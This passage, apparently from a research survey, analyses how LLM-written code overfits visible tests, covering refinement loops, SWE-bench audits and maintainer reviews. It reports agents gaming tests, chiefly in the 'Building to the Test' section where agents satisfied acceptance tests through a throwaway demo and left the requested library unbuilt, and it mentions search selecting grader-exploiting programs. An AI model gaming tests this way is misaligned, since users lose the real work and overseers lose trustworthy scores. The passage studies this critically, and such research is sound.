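A report of this search would show steady progress even though no program was better than any other. This effect is called the optimiser's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Oved and colleagues cite that paper as a reason why the best score from several runs rises with the number of runs. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the related term "winner's curse" and warns that ordinary confidence intervals for a selected winner can be too optimistic.

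Selection still helps despite the winner's curse. If the programs' true speeds also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 around a mean of 100, the best of 100 measurements is about 118 on average, and the true speed of the program that produced it is about 109 on average. The selected program is therefore faster than a typical one, but its true advantage is only about half as large as the measured one.

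A lucky measurement can also make a search discard a real improvement. If a program with a true speed of 100 scores 112, a search that keeps only the top scorer will compare later programs with that 112. A program with a true speed of 105 would score above 112 in only about 8% of measurements, so the search would usually discard it.

Re-evaluating the best programs is a simple way to correct an inflated final score. In the transaction-scheduling problem, the grader drew a random workload for each evaluation, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run to keep a single lucky draw from inflating its score.

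If tests always give the same result, running them again does not show whether a good result was luck. A program may handle the 20 fixed inputs in a suite but fail on others, and only new inputs can expose this. Circle packing has neither run-to-run variation nor luck in the choice of inputs, because the grader computes the sum of the radii exactly and that sum is the whole objective.

A similar limitation applies to language models used as graders. Averaging several ratings, as PSEARCH does, reduces random variation but not mistakes that the ratings share. In a set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. According to Iyengar, given enough attempts, a majority vote makes accepted answers less trustworthy exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of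 correct ones.

When a system always picks the highest-scoring candidate, its success has a different ceiling. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the chance of success approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. A grader can therefore be accurate on most programs and still guide a large search poorly. If a program that exploits the grader can outscore every genuine solution, a large enough search will eventually select it, as happened when Oved and colleagues ran more seeds on transaction scheduling.

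### Why ordinary code is more likely to be right

The bound for many candidates treats all wrong patches as equally likely, so it predicts far more overfitting than language models show. Even a program of a few lines has an enormous number of possible variants, and many of them pass any given test suite. Older repair tools had this problem. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined 1,104 of their search spaces and found that they typically contained at most one correct patch per bug, while wrong patches that passed the tests were usually orders of magnitude more common. Enlarging a search space to include more correct patches could even reduce the number of bugs a tool fixed correctly, partly because the extra wrong patches kept the tool from finding the correct ones.

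A language model is more likely to write programs that resemble human code, because it has learned from a great deal of it. The probabilities it gives to programs before any test has run are called its prior. The full leap-year rule appears in many programs, while a special case for 1900 is rare. Suppose a model wrote the full rule in 60% of attempts and the special case in 2%, and nothing else it wrote passed. Then 97% of its passing patches would be correct, even though the same three tests would also accept a vast number of strange programs.

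Even without a language model, passing tests is stronger evidence for a short program than for a long one, because there are fewer short programs. With 128 possible characters, there are at most 128¹⁰ programs of ten characters and 128¹⁰⁰ of a hundred. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the earlier bound that takes length into account. Under this version, being 95% sure that a passing program is wrong on at most 10% of inputs requires about 570 random tests for a program of ten characters and about 5,000 for one of a hundred. Few functions have that many tests, so if short patches generalise in practice, the small number of short programs cannot be the whole explanation.

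Singhal and colleagues tested how much a language model adds. Each of their 13 tasks had a hidden rule that sorted inputs into two classes, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. They gave the model 100 labelled examples, and it wrote up to five programs. They used another 100 examples, withheld from the model, to choose which program to keep, and 10,000 more to measure how well it generalised.

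This design satisfies the third assumption of the bound, because the programs do not depend on the second set of examples. If one of five programs gets all 100 of these examples right, there is less than a 5% risk that it is wrong on more than 4.5% of inputs.

GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, found programs with perfect test accuracy on 10 of the 13 tasks when it could run code while it worked. In one of those 10, the answer depended on whether the number of 1s in ten secret positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. A genetic algorithm that evolved logical formulas without a language model reached 54% on this task, where guessing gives 50%. Singhal and colleagues examined three tasks more closely, including this one. The length-based bound gave no guarantee for any of the three at 200 examples, yet GPT-5's programs were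 perfect.

GPT-5's success depended on computation as well as its prior. Without the ability to run code, it reached perfect accuracy on only one task. It found the ten secret positions by treating the examples as a system of equations and solving it. Its prior probably helped it to recognise what kind of rule might be involved.

The same experiments suggest that the prior can stop helping when there are too few examples. With only ten in total, GPT-5 wrote programs that fitted all of them on each of the three tasks, but these programs were right on only 49% to 51% of new inputs. Many ordinary-looking rules fit ten examples, and the prior was not enough to identify the intended one.

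A model can also miss a correct program, even a short and familiar one, when nothing in the examples points to the rule. In one task, the label came from SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. A Python program for this rule takes only a few lines, but GPT-5 did no better than guessing.

Unfamiliar variations of a rule can also lower accuracy. GPT-5 recognised prime numbers perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the rule was whether the input plus 47 was prime. Singhal and colleagues also rescaled the inputs of five ordinary datasets, such as income records, so that the model would not recognise them. Its programs did about as well as standard machine-learning methods and were the best on only one dataset. Singhal and colleagues expect the prior to help less as programs become longer or less like those the model has learned from,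 as would be the case for many changes to large repositories.

Finally, some wrong patches are short and look natural. A patch that treats no century year as a leap year looks natural because people make that mistake. Most of GenProg's plausible patches amount to a single deletion, which is as short as an edit can be. Feedback can also make an unnatural patch more likely. A model that has read that 1900 should return 28 is more likely to write a special case for 1900 than one that has read only the bug report. In a long search, later prompts may be full of failed patches and odd-looking survivors, which makes the model more likely to continue in the same style.

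## How refined patches do on held-out tests

Measuring whether refinement makes passing patches more or less trustworthy in practice requires running held-out tests on them before and after refinement. Ahmed and colleagues did this with real repository issues.

### Refining against generated tests

Their experiment covers 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each issue, a repair system called Agentless produced a patch, and a test generator called e-Otter++ produced a test from the issue and the original code, without seeing the patch. But both tools used the same language model, so they could misread an issue in the same way.

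A generated test should fail on the original code, which still has the bug, and pass on the patched code. If it does, the loop stops. Otherwise, the model reads the test, the changed functions and the output of both runs, and decides whether to revise the patch or the test. It also picks out the line it thinks is faulty, the relevant line of the issue, and a further function it wants to read. The revised pair replaces the old one if it earns a higher reward:

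reward = ⅓ × F + ⅓ × P + ⅓ × C

The reward is the average of F, P and C. F is 1 if the test fails on the original code, and P is 1 if it passes on the patched code; otherwise each is 0. C is coverage, the share of the patch's added and deleted lines that the test runs. For example, a test that fails on both versions and runs six of ten changed lines gets a reward of ⅓ + 0 + 0.2 = 0.53. If the test still fails on both versions after a revision but now runs every changed line, the reward rises to 0.67, and the loop continues from that revision. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds.

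This formula does not depend on the issue's requirements, so a patch and a test based on the same misreading of the issue can earn the full reward.

| Model | Stage | Patches that pass the generated test | Of these, fail hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
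| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

With Claude, the loop worked on the 220 patches that had failed their generated tests and got 22 of them to pass. Of those 22, 14 failed the hidden tests and eight passed. One of the eight had already passed the hidden tests before refinement, and the loop also broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five issues out of 449.

Refinement may not have caused the difference between the 64% failure rate among the refined patches and the 22% among the original ones, because the loop only received issues on which the first patch and the test disagreed. Many of these issues were probably harder, and on hard issues a larger share of the passing patches are wrong whatever the method. A fairer comparison would draw fresh patches for the same 220 issues, keep those that passed, and count how many failed the hidden tests. Without that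 control, the result shows only that a patch that passed after refinement in this loop deserves less trust than one that passed at once. The hidden tests can also be wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as having tests that require details the issue never mentions.

In 18 of its 22 successful refinements, Claude changed only the patch and left the generated test unchanged. This matters because refining against a wrong test can make a reasonable patch worse, and TDD-Agent did best when its models could also correct their tests.

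A refined patch can be too narrow, as in django-12308, an issue in the web framework Django. Django's administration pages displayed read-only JSON data as Python text, with single quotes where JSON requires double quotes. The first patch failed the generated test. The refined patch passed that test but failed other cases in the developers' test.

The developers' test includes a dictionary whose key is a pair of values. JSON cannot represent such a key, so Python's conversion function, `json.dumps`, raises an error. The page should then show the Python text instead. A patch that catches the error and displays the field as empty would hide the data, but it would still pass any test that used only ordinary dictionaries.

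### Hiding the tests and revealing the true ones

If the model overfits because it can read the generated test, not showing it the test might reduce overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by replacing the test with a pass/fail flag, both with and without the extra information about suspect lines and functions. The table shows the newly passing patches that failed the hidden tests.

| What the model received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
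|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Pass/fail flag and extra information | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Pass/fail flag only | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Hiding everything but the flag reduced the number of wrong patches, but also the number of correct ones, from eight to six with Claude and from nine to five with GPT-4o. The percentages rose in three of the four comparisons with the full prompt. With so few patches, these differences could easily be due to chance.

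Hiding the test from the model is unlikely to help much. It stops the model from copying an expected value into the code, but the loop still keeps any patch that passes, even if the test checks the wrong behaviour or misses a case.

Ahmed and colleagues then let the loop use the developers' own tests. Those tests were no longer held out, so the researchers used regression tests to evaluate the patches. Of the patches that passed the developers' tests, 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) failed regression tests. These rates are lower than 25.5% and 35.9% partly because regression tests are a weaker check, since they test only whether old behaviour still works.

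Even with the true tests, the gain was modest. The paper reports that the number of resolved issues rose from 229 to 243 with Claude, a gain of about 3% of the benchmark. The exact gain is uncertain because these totals are hard to reconcile with the 210 patches that the paper lists as passing both sets of tests.

Tests shown to a model during refinement no longer give independent evidence that its code is correct. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) has a model write regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. After each attempt, the model received examples of strings that its pattern wrongly accepted or rejected. It passed all 24 checks on 5 of 30 tasks at the first attempt, and on all 30 after revision. But when the researchers tried new strings that probed boundaries, repetitions and broad character classes, seven of the 30 patterns failed, an overfitting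 rate of 23%. Revision still made real progress on most tasks.

Larger tasks leave more room for this. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents had to build a library, and some could use the acceptance tests as they worked. Those agents passed the tests by putting the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library unused or missing. Agents without the tests built too little of the library. Access to the tests therefore improved the score without necessarily producing the library the user had asked for.

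### Evidence that refinement helps

Refinement can also raise hidden-test scores considerably. In *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, translated ten programs into other programming languages over five sessions each. Every session started with an empty conversation but kept the files from the one before, so the agent could repair and extend its earlier translation. The agent never saw the hidden tests, which ran the finished program from outside and compared its behaviour with the original's.

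The average share of hidden tests passed rose from 66.6% after the first session to 77.6% after the fifth. Most of that gain came from tokei, a program that counts lines of code. Its first translation contained a critical bug and passed 7.6% of the tests, while the final version passed 96.4%. The average for the other nine programs rose only from 73.2% to 75.5%.

| Program | First session | Fifth session |
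|---|---|---|
| tokei | 7.6% | 96.4% |
| httpie-xh | 86.1% | 96.0% |
| jq-gojq | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| taskwarrior | 19.9% | 21.1% |
| charcoal-cli | 2.6% | 1.5% |

*Hidden tests passed by five of the ten translated programs*

A fresh attempt might have fixed the tokei translation just as well. A single Claude Code session reached 87.2% on the same program in the benchmark's main experiment, though with a different configuration. Li and colleagues did not compare five successive sessions with the best of five fresh ones, so their results show that more work on a translation can help, but not that it works better than making independent attempts. The experiment with successive sessions was also preliminary, with one series per program.

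Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, used a better control. To isolate the effect of feedback, they started each refinement loop from the same draft as the run without refinement. They tested four versions of Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. The models wrote small Python functions that had to do a job, such as checking a web address or deleting a file, without introducing a security hole.

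The hidden tests covered different kinds of input from the visible ones. For example, one function that validated web addresses passed every visible test but failed on addresses with many subdomains, with user details before the host name, or with encoded separators. People reviewed most of the tests, and the researchers checked that a secure program passed them and a deliberately vulnerable one failed.

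Of 465 drafts, 213 passed all the visible tests, but 12 of these (5.6%) failed the hidden tests. The models revised the remaining 252 up to twice, using the raw output of the failed tests. Afterwards, 360 of the 465 programs passed the visible tests, and 49 of those (13.6%) failed the hidden ones.

Refinement therefore made 147 more programs pass the visible tests, but 37 of them failed the hidden tests. That failure rate is 25%, compared with 5.6% for the drafts that passed without refinement. This resembles Ahmed and colleagues' result, and the same caution applies, because the models revised only the drafts that had failed.

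But here the benefit was much larger. Refinement fixed 83 programs that had failed the hidden tests and broke three that had passed them, a net gain of 80 programs, or 17% of all the drafts. The loop therefore produces more correct programs, but a program that passes the visible tests is less likely to be correct. The higher overfitting rate makes a final check more valuable, but it isn't a reason to avoid refinement.

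This result probably differs from Ahmed and colleagues' net gain of five issues for more than one reason. The programs were small and the visible tests were generally sound, so a failed test usually meant a real fault in the program. In a large repository with a generated test, the fault may be in the test or in code the model has not read.

Liang and colleagues also tried a structured report that put security failures first. It produced 80 repairs and no reversals, and 13.9% of the programs that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. Whether the model got feedback mattered much more than how the feedback was presented. On the same drafts, the structured report and raw output each did better six times, and they tied 453 times.

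Showing the model all the visible tests before it wrote anything had a larger effect on both numbers. With this method, 389 programs passed the visible tests, and 73 of those (18.8%) failed the hidden ones. But the other 316 passed both sets, compared with 201 of the original drafts. The method did worse than a prompt without tests in two of the nine model-benchmark combinations, one of which involved DeepSeek.

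That DeepSeek case also shows that a loop of this kind can't improve programs that already pass the tests it uses. All 55 programs that the model wrote after reading the tests passed them, so there was nothing to revise and more rounds would not have helped, although 18% of the programs failed the hidden tests. The study has only 31 tasks, and none of its differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the paired repairs are fairly direct evidence that feedback can fix code in ways that carry over to new tests.

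### Coding without public tests

Perhaps a model could avoid overfitting by refining its code without any supplied tests. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) tested this by comparing two systems on 80 recent programming problems. CodeSIM runs its program on the problem's public examples, revises it if one fails, and accepts it once they pass. In DryRUN, the model invents an input, works through the code on that input without running it, and revises its plan and program based on what it finds.

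With GPT-5 mini, DryRUN solved 67.5% of the problems and CodeSIM solved 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM solved 74.6%. Silva and Perera consider both differences within the variation between runs.

Silva and Perera also measured an "overconfidence gap", the share of problems on which a program passes the public examples but fails the private tests. On the 37 hard problems, CodeSIM had the largest gap with both models, which they attribute to overfitting to easy examples.

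Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but the gap alone does not establish it. CodeSIM keeps revising until the public examples pass, so its wrong programs are especially likely to pass those examples and fail the private tests. A method whose wrong programs fail both would have no gap. With Gemini, CodeSIM had the larger gap and still solved more of the hard problems, 57.7% to 49.6%. With GPT-5 mini it solved fewer, 41.4% to 53.2%, which fits the overfitting explanation better.

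Removing the examples from a simple prompt without refinement also raised accuracy slightly, from 40.8% to 46.3% with GPT-5 mini and from 60.4% to 62.9% with Gemini. However, the researchers replaced the examples with a written description of the input and output formats, which may have helped. The comparison therefore suggests only that a few easy examples add less than one might expect. It is weak evidence about bug reports, where a failing test often contains details that the bug description leaves out.

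### What newer models gain from their own tests

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the repository experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, and it uses models from 2026. One agent wrote a test, and another revised the patch up to five times but could not change the test. The system submitted the patch as soon as it passed.

| Source of the test | Qwen 3.5 35B, Verified | GPT-5.6, Verified | GPT-5.6, Pro |
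|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Same model as the repairer | 57.3% | 85.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | as above | as above |
| Developers' tests | 69.4% | 89.7% | 73.4% |

*Issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro*

With its own tests, GPT-5.6 resolved 4.2 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than with no test, while Qwen resolved 3.9 points less. Test quality seems to explain the difference. GPT-5.6 wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for 87.8% of the issues, compared with 22.2% for Qwen. With GPT-5.6's tests, Qwen resolved 4.1 points more than with no test, so it could use good feedback. Qwen's own tests presumably led it to change patches that had been right.

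These percentages come from hidden tests, but in the last row the loop had already used some of those tests as feedback, so that row overstates what perfect generated tests would achieve. The loops also used more computation than the runs without a test. Tao and colleagues report issues resolved rather than the share of passing patches that fail the hidden tests, so their results do not give an overfitting rate to compare with 25.5%.

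On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests added 0.7 points, whereas the developers' tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of what these issues require. Issues in Pro have an average of 14 hidden tests for the requested behaviour, compared with three in Verified. If they are right, using a stronger model shifts the problem to larger changes, where a correct test can still miss most of the required behaviour.

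Agents that choose their own tests have a similar problem. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent had seen the repository's tests pass.

Yang and colleagues also used the recordings to study agents that kept editing after a pass, looking at runs in which the same patch had passed twice. With Qwen 3.6 27B in the SWE-agent framework, the agent changed the patch afterwards in 40% of these runs. For every 100 changed patches, the number that passed the hidden tests rose by about eight. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in another framework, it fell by about 18. Once a patch passes the visible tests, the agent can no longer use them to check whether an edit is an improvement, so whether the edit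 helps depends on the model's own judgement.

*FeatureArc* (2026) found an even weaker connection between visible and hidden results. Agents added features to a program in stages and usually ran tests of their own. The hidden tests of the new feature passed 52.7% of the time when the agents' own tests passed at the end of a stage, and 45.2% of the time when the agents' tests failed. After a stage that had failed the hidden tests, a later pass on the agents' own tests correctly indicated a hidden pass only 24.5% of the time, and the agents rarely noticed their earlier mistakes.

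Some of these failures came from mismatched names and formats. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile, most often because the agent had left out an expected name or used different types. Such a feature might still work for a user who called it as the agent intended, so 47% is probably too high an estimate of the share of faulty features.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on the same code. Leaving the tests for earlier requests in the repository raised success by four to five percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. These visible tests protected old behaviour, but they also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on, and they counted towards the final grade. The gain therefore reflects both better code and better knowledge of the tests used for grading.

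A small experiment with even newer models found no effect from refining patches without new test results. Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each other's patches and then revise their own. In the 40 runs that finished, four patches passed the hidden tests both before and after the review, and 36 failed both times. But the reviewers had little chance to succeed, because the agents worked under tight limits and, for nine of the 12 issues, saw only the title. No patch for those nine issues passed.

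### More rounds on long tasks

Most of these loops ran for only a few rounds. *SpecBench* followed longer searches in which agents built whole programs, such as a database or a compiler. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests checked them in combination. The study measured the gap between the two as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

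Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. In a typical failure, a database could join two tables and group rows, but could not group the rows of a joined table. The agent had written a separate routine for each feature, and the routines did not share the information they needed.

More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the worst cases often became worse. A strategy that always kept the best version so far had a flatter curve, but its gap did not disappear. A gap can grow because visible scores rise while held-out scores stay the same, in which case the extra search would be wasted but would not have made the programs worse.

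Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required conflicting changes to closely connected code. Better tests helped when the agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed.

### The gaps compared

The fourth column below gives the share of patches or programs that passed the guide but failed the judge. For SpecBench, it gives the gap between the two in percentage points of tests passed. The last column gives the effect of refinement on held-out results, where the study measured it.

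| Study | What guided the loop | What judged the result | Gap | Change in held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generated test | Developers' and regression tests | 21.8% before, 25.5% after | +5 of 449 issues |
| Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4o | Generated test | Developers' and regression tests | 33.0% before, 35.9% after | Net change not reported |
| Ahmed and colleagues, true tests revealed | Developers' tests | Regression tests | 5.8% with Claude, 11.3% with GPT-4o | About +3% of issues with Claude |
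| Liang and colleagues, raw feedback | Visible function and security tests | Tests of other kinds of input | 5.6% before, 13.6% after | +80 of 465 programs |
| Li and colleagues, RepoMod-Bench | Agent's own checks | Hidden tests of the whole program | No visible tests supplied | +11.0 points, mostly from one program |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Its own generated test | Developers' and regression tests | Not reported | +4.2 points on Verified, +0.7 on Pro |
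| Tao and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 35B | Its own generated test | Developers' and regression tests | Not reported | −3.9 points |
| *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* | 24 checks per task | New strings | 23% after | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Repository's tests, run by the agent | Developers' and regression tests | About 30% | Varied by model |
| *FeatureArc* | Agent's own tests | Hidden tests of the new feature | 47% | Not measured |
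| *SpecBench*, Claude Code | Tests of single features | Tests of combined features | 43 to 48 points | Not reported here as a single figure |

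## Wrong patches that pass the benchmark's hidden tests

Most experiments on real repositories count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests. But those tests also check only some of the intended behaviour, and the developers who wrote them did not design them to grade other people's patches.

### Where the hidden tests come from

SWE-bench draws its tasks from merged pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that each pull request had to be linked to a reported issue and include changes to the project's tests. The benchmark includes a task only if the relevant tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

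To grade a new patch, the benchmark's software adds the developers' test changes to the patched project. It then runs the tests that the developers' fix turned from failing to passing, along with regression tests, and the patch has to pass them all.

Developers have little reason to test for mistakes they did not make, so a patch that makes one of those mistakes can pass their tests. The tests may also call a function by a name the developers chose while writing the fix, in which case a correct patch that uses another name fails.

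SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and 500 were kept, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The review concentrated on vague issues and tests that would reject valid fixes, so it offered less protection against tests that accept wrong ones.

### A wrong patch that passed

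*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy normally evaluates expressions as soon as a program creates them, but a programmer can turn this off. With evaluation off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates.

The faulty check calls `im(c)` to get the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises the error if the result counts as true in Python. The imaginary part of 1 is 0, which counts as false. But with evaluation off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression, which counts as true.

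```python
# Original check (all three versions are simplified)
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("not a real point")

# Patch by CodeStory, a coding agent
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("not a real point")

# Developers' fix
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("not a real point")
```

CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the false alarm, but it also lets through points that actually have an imaginary coordinate.

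| Version | (1, 2), evaluation off | (i, 1), evaluation on | (i, 1), evaluation off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Error (wrong) | Error | Error |
| CodeStory's patch | Accepted | Error | Accepted (wrong) |
| Developers' fix | Accepted | Error | Error |

The benchmark's tests did not cover the last column, so the patch passed, much as GenProg's deletions had.

### How many passing patches are wrong

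Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The patches came from CodeStory and two other leading agents of the time, so the results are dated. The first problem was that grading ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed.

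They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour. One undecided patch let users save figures in the plotting library matplotlib, but a reloaded figure no longer had access to its drawing canvas. A figure reloaded with the developers' fix kept that access, but the issue did not require either behaviour.

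Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that had worked before, six fixed only some of the affected inputs, three added a harmful change unrelated to the fix, and two contained plain coding errors. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22 patches.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong, counting none of the undecided patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. Neither figure includes faults that the generated tests did not reveal.

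In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also compared agents' patches with the developers' fixes on new tests and reviewed any disagreements by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with too few tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing values when fitting a curve. The original test only used data with values missing from both x and y, so a patch that raised an error when only x had missing values still passed.

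UTBoost also found that SWE-bench's software could misread a test's name in the results log if the entry ran over two lines. Correcting this changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and revealed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, re-graded patches from 30 agents at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. It started from the developers' fix and generated tests for nearby code that the existing tests did not run. It then used a language model to write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

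Some of those rejections are debatable. One issue asked Django to change how it passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix also converted the password to text. 25 agents' patches did not, so they failed when the new tests used a numeric password, which the issue didn't clearly cover. SWE-ABS includes steps to loosen tests that follow the developers' fix too closely, but language models make most of these judgements, so 19.8% may be too high.

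An early manual review, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), judged 12.5% of one GPT-4 agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete.

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Judged wrong | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | One agent, GPT-4 | 12.5%, plus 9.8% incomplete | Manual review |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | About 11% (estimate) | All developers' tests, generated tests and manual review of a sample |
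| UTBoost | 584, only on tasks with weak tests | 15.7% | Generated tests, with disagreements reviewed by hand |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | Generated tests |

The UTBoost percentage comes from only 26 tasks chosen for their weak tests, so it is not an estimate of the error rate across the benchmark. The other audits suggest that roughly a tenth to a quarter of passing patches were wrong or incomplete.

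### Right patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of its tests reject correct patches. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its 2025 model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, including tests that enforced unstated implementation details (35.5%) and tests of functionality the issue never requested (18.8%).

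One issue for pylint, a Python code checker, is a request to show type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. A patch that displays the hints correctly but uses another function name fails before any test runs. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

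The 59.4% figure applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI selected, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Aggarwal and Hu's 23% figure, for tests that require unstated details, comes from all 500.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning models had been trained on the benchmark's tasks or solutions. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and each could reproduce details of some fixes or issue descriptions. A model that has memorised an arbitrary name can pass an overly strict test that an equally good patch without that name would fail. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

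### What maintainers object to

Reviewers can notice faults that no test covers, but they also reject patches for reasons unrelated to how the code behaves. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting patches and considered none ready to merge.

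Only four of those 15 passed the tests, and one of the four had a fault in its core behaviour. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do the original task, but it calls these estimates very rough.

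METR's larger 2026 study found that maintainers would reject about half of test-passing patches. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The average adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

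Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly solve the issue.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch solved the issue but damaged something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for instance, or ignored the project's conventions.

METR told them to ignore missing tests, which had counted against every passing patch in its earlier study.

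A patch fails to generalise only if its core behaviour is wrong or it breaks other code. A clumsy patch can still give the right answer on every input, so the half that maintainers would reject is not an overfitting rate. The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches with faulty core behaviour than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, improved mostly on quality.

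The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR asked whether maintainers would merge particular patches that had failed. Maintainers could still reject a patch that had failed an unfair test, either because it was wrong or because its quality was too low.

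### How this changes the evidence on refinement

Errors in the hidden tests can make a measured overfitting rate too high or too low. Ahmed and colleagues measured a rate of 21.8% for Claude before refinement, with 50 failures among 229 patches. If 11% of the other 179 were also wrong, the true rate would be about 30%. If, in addition, ten of the 50 failures were correct patches, the rate would be about 26%. The ten is a made-up number, since no audit has checked those patches.

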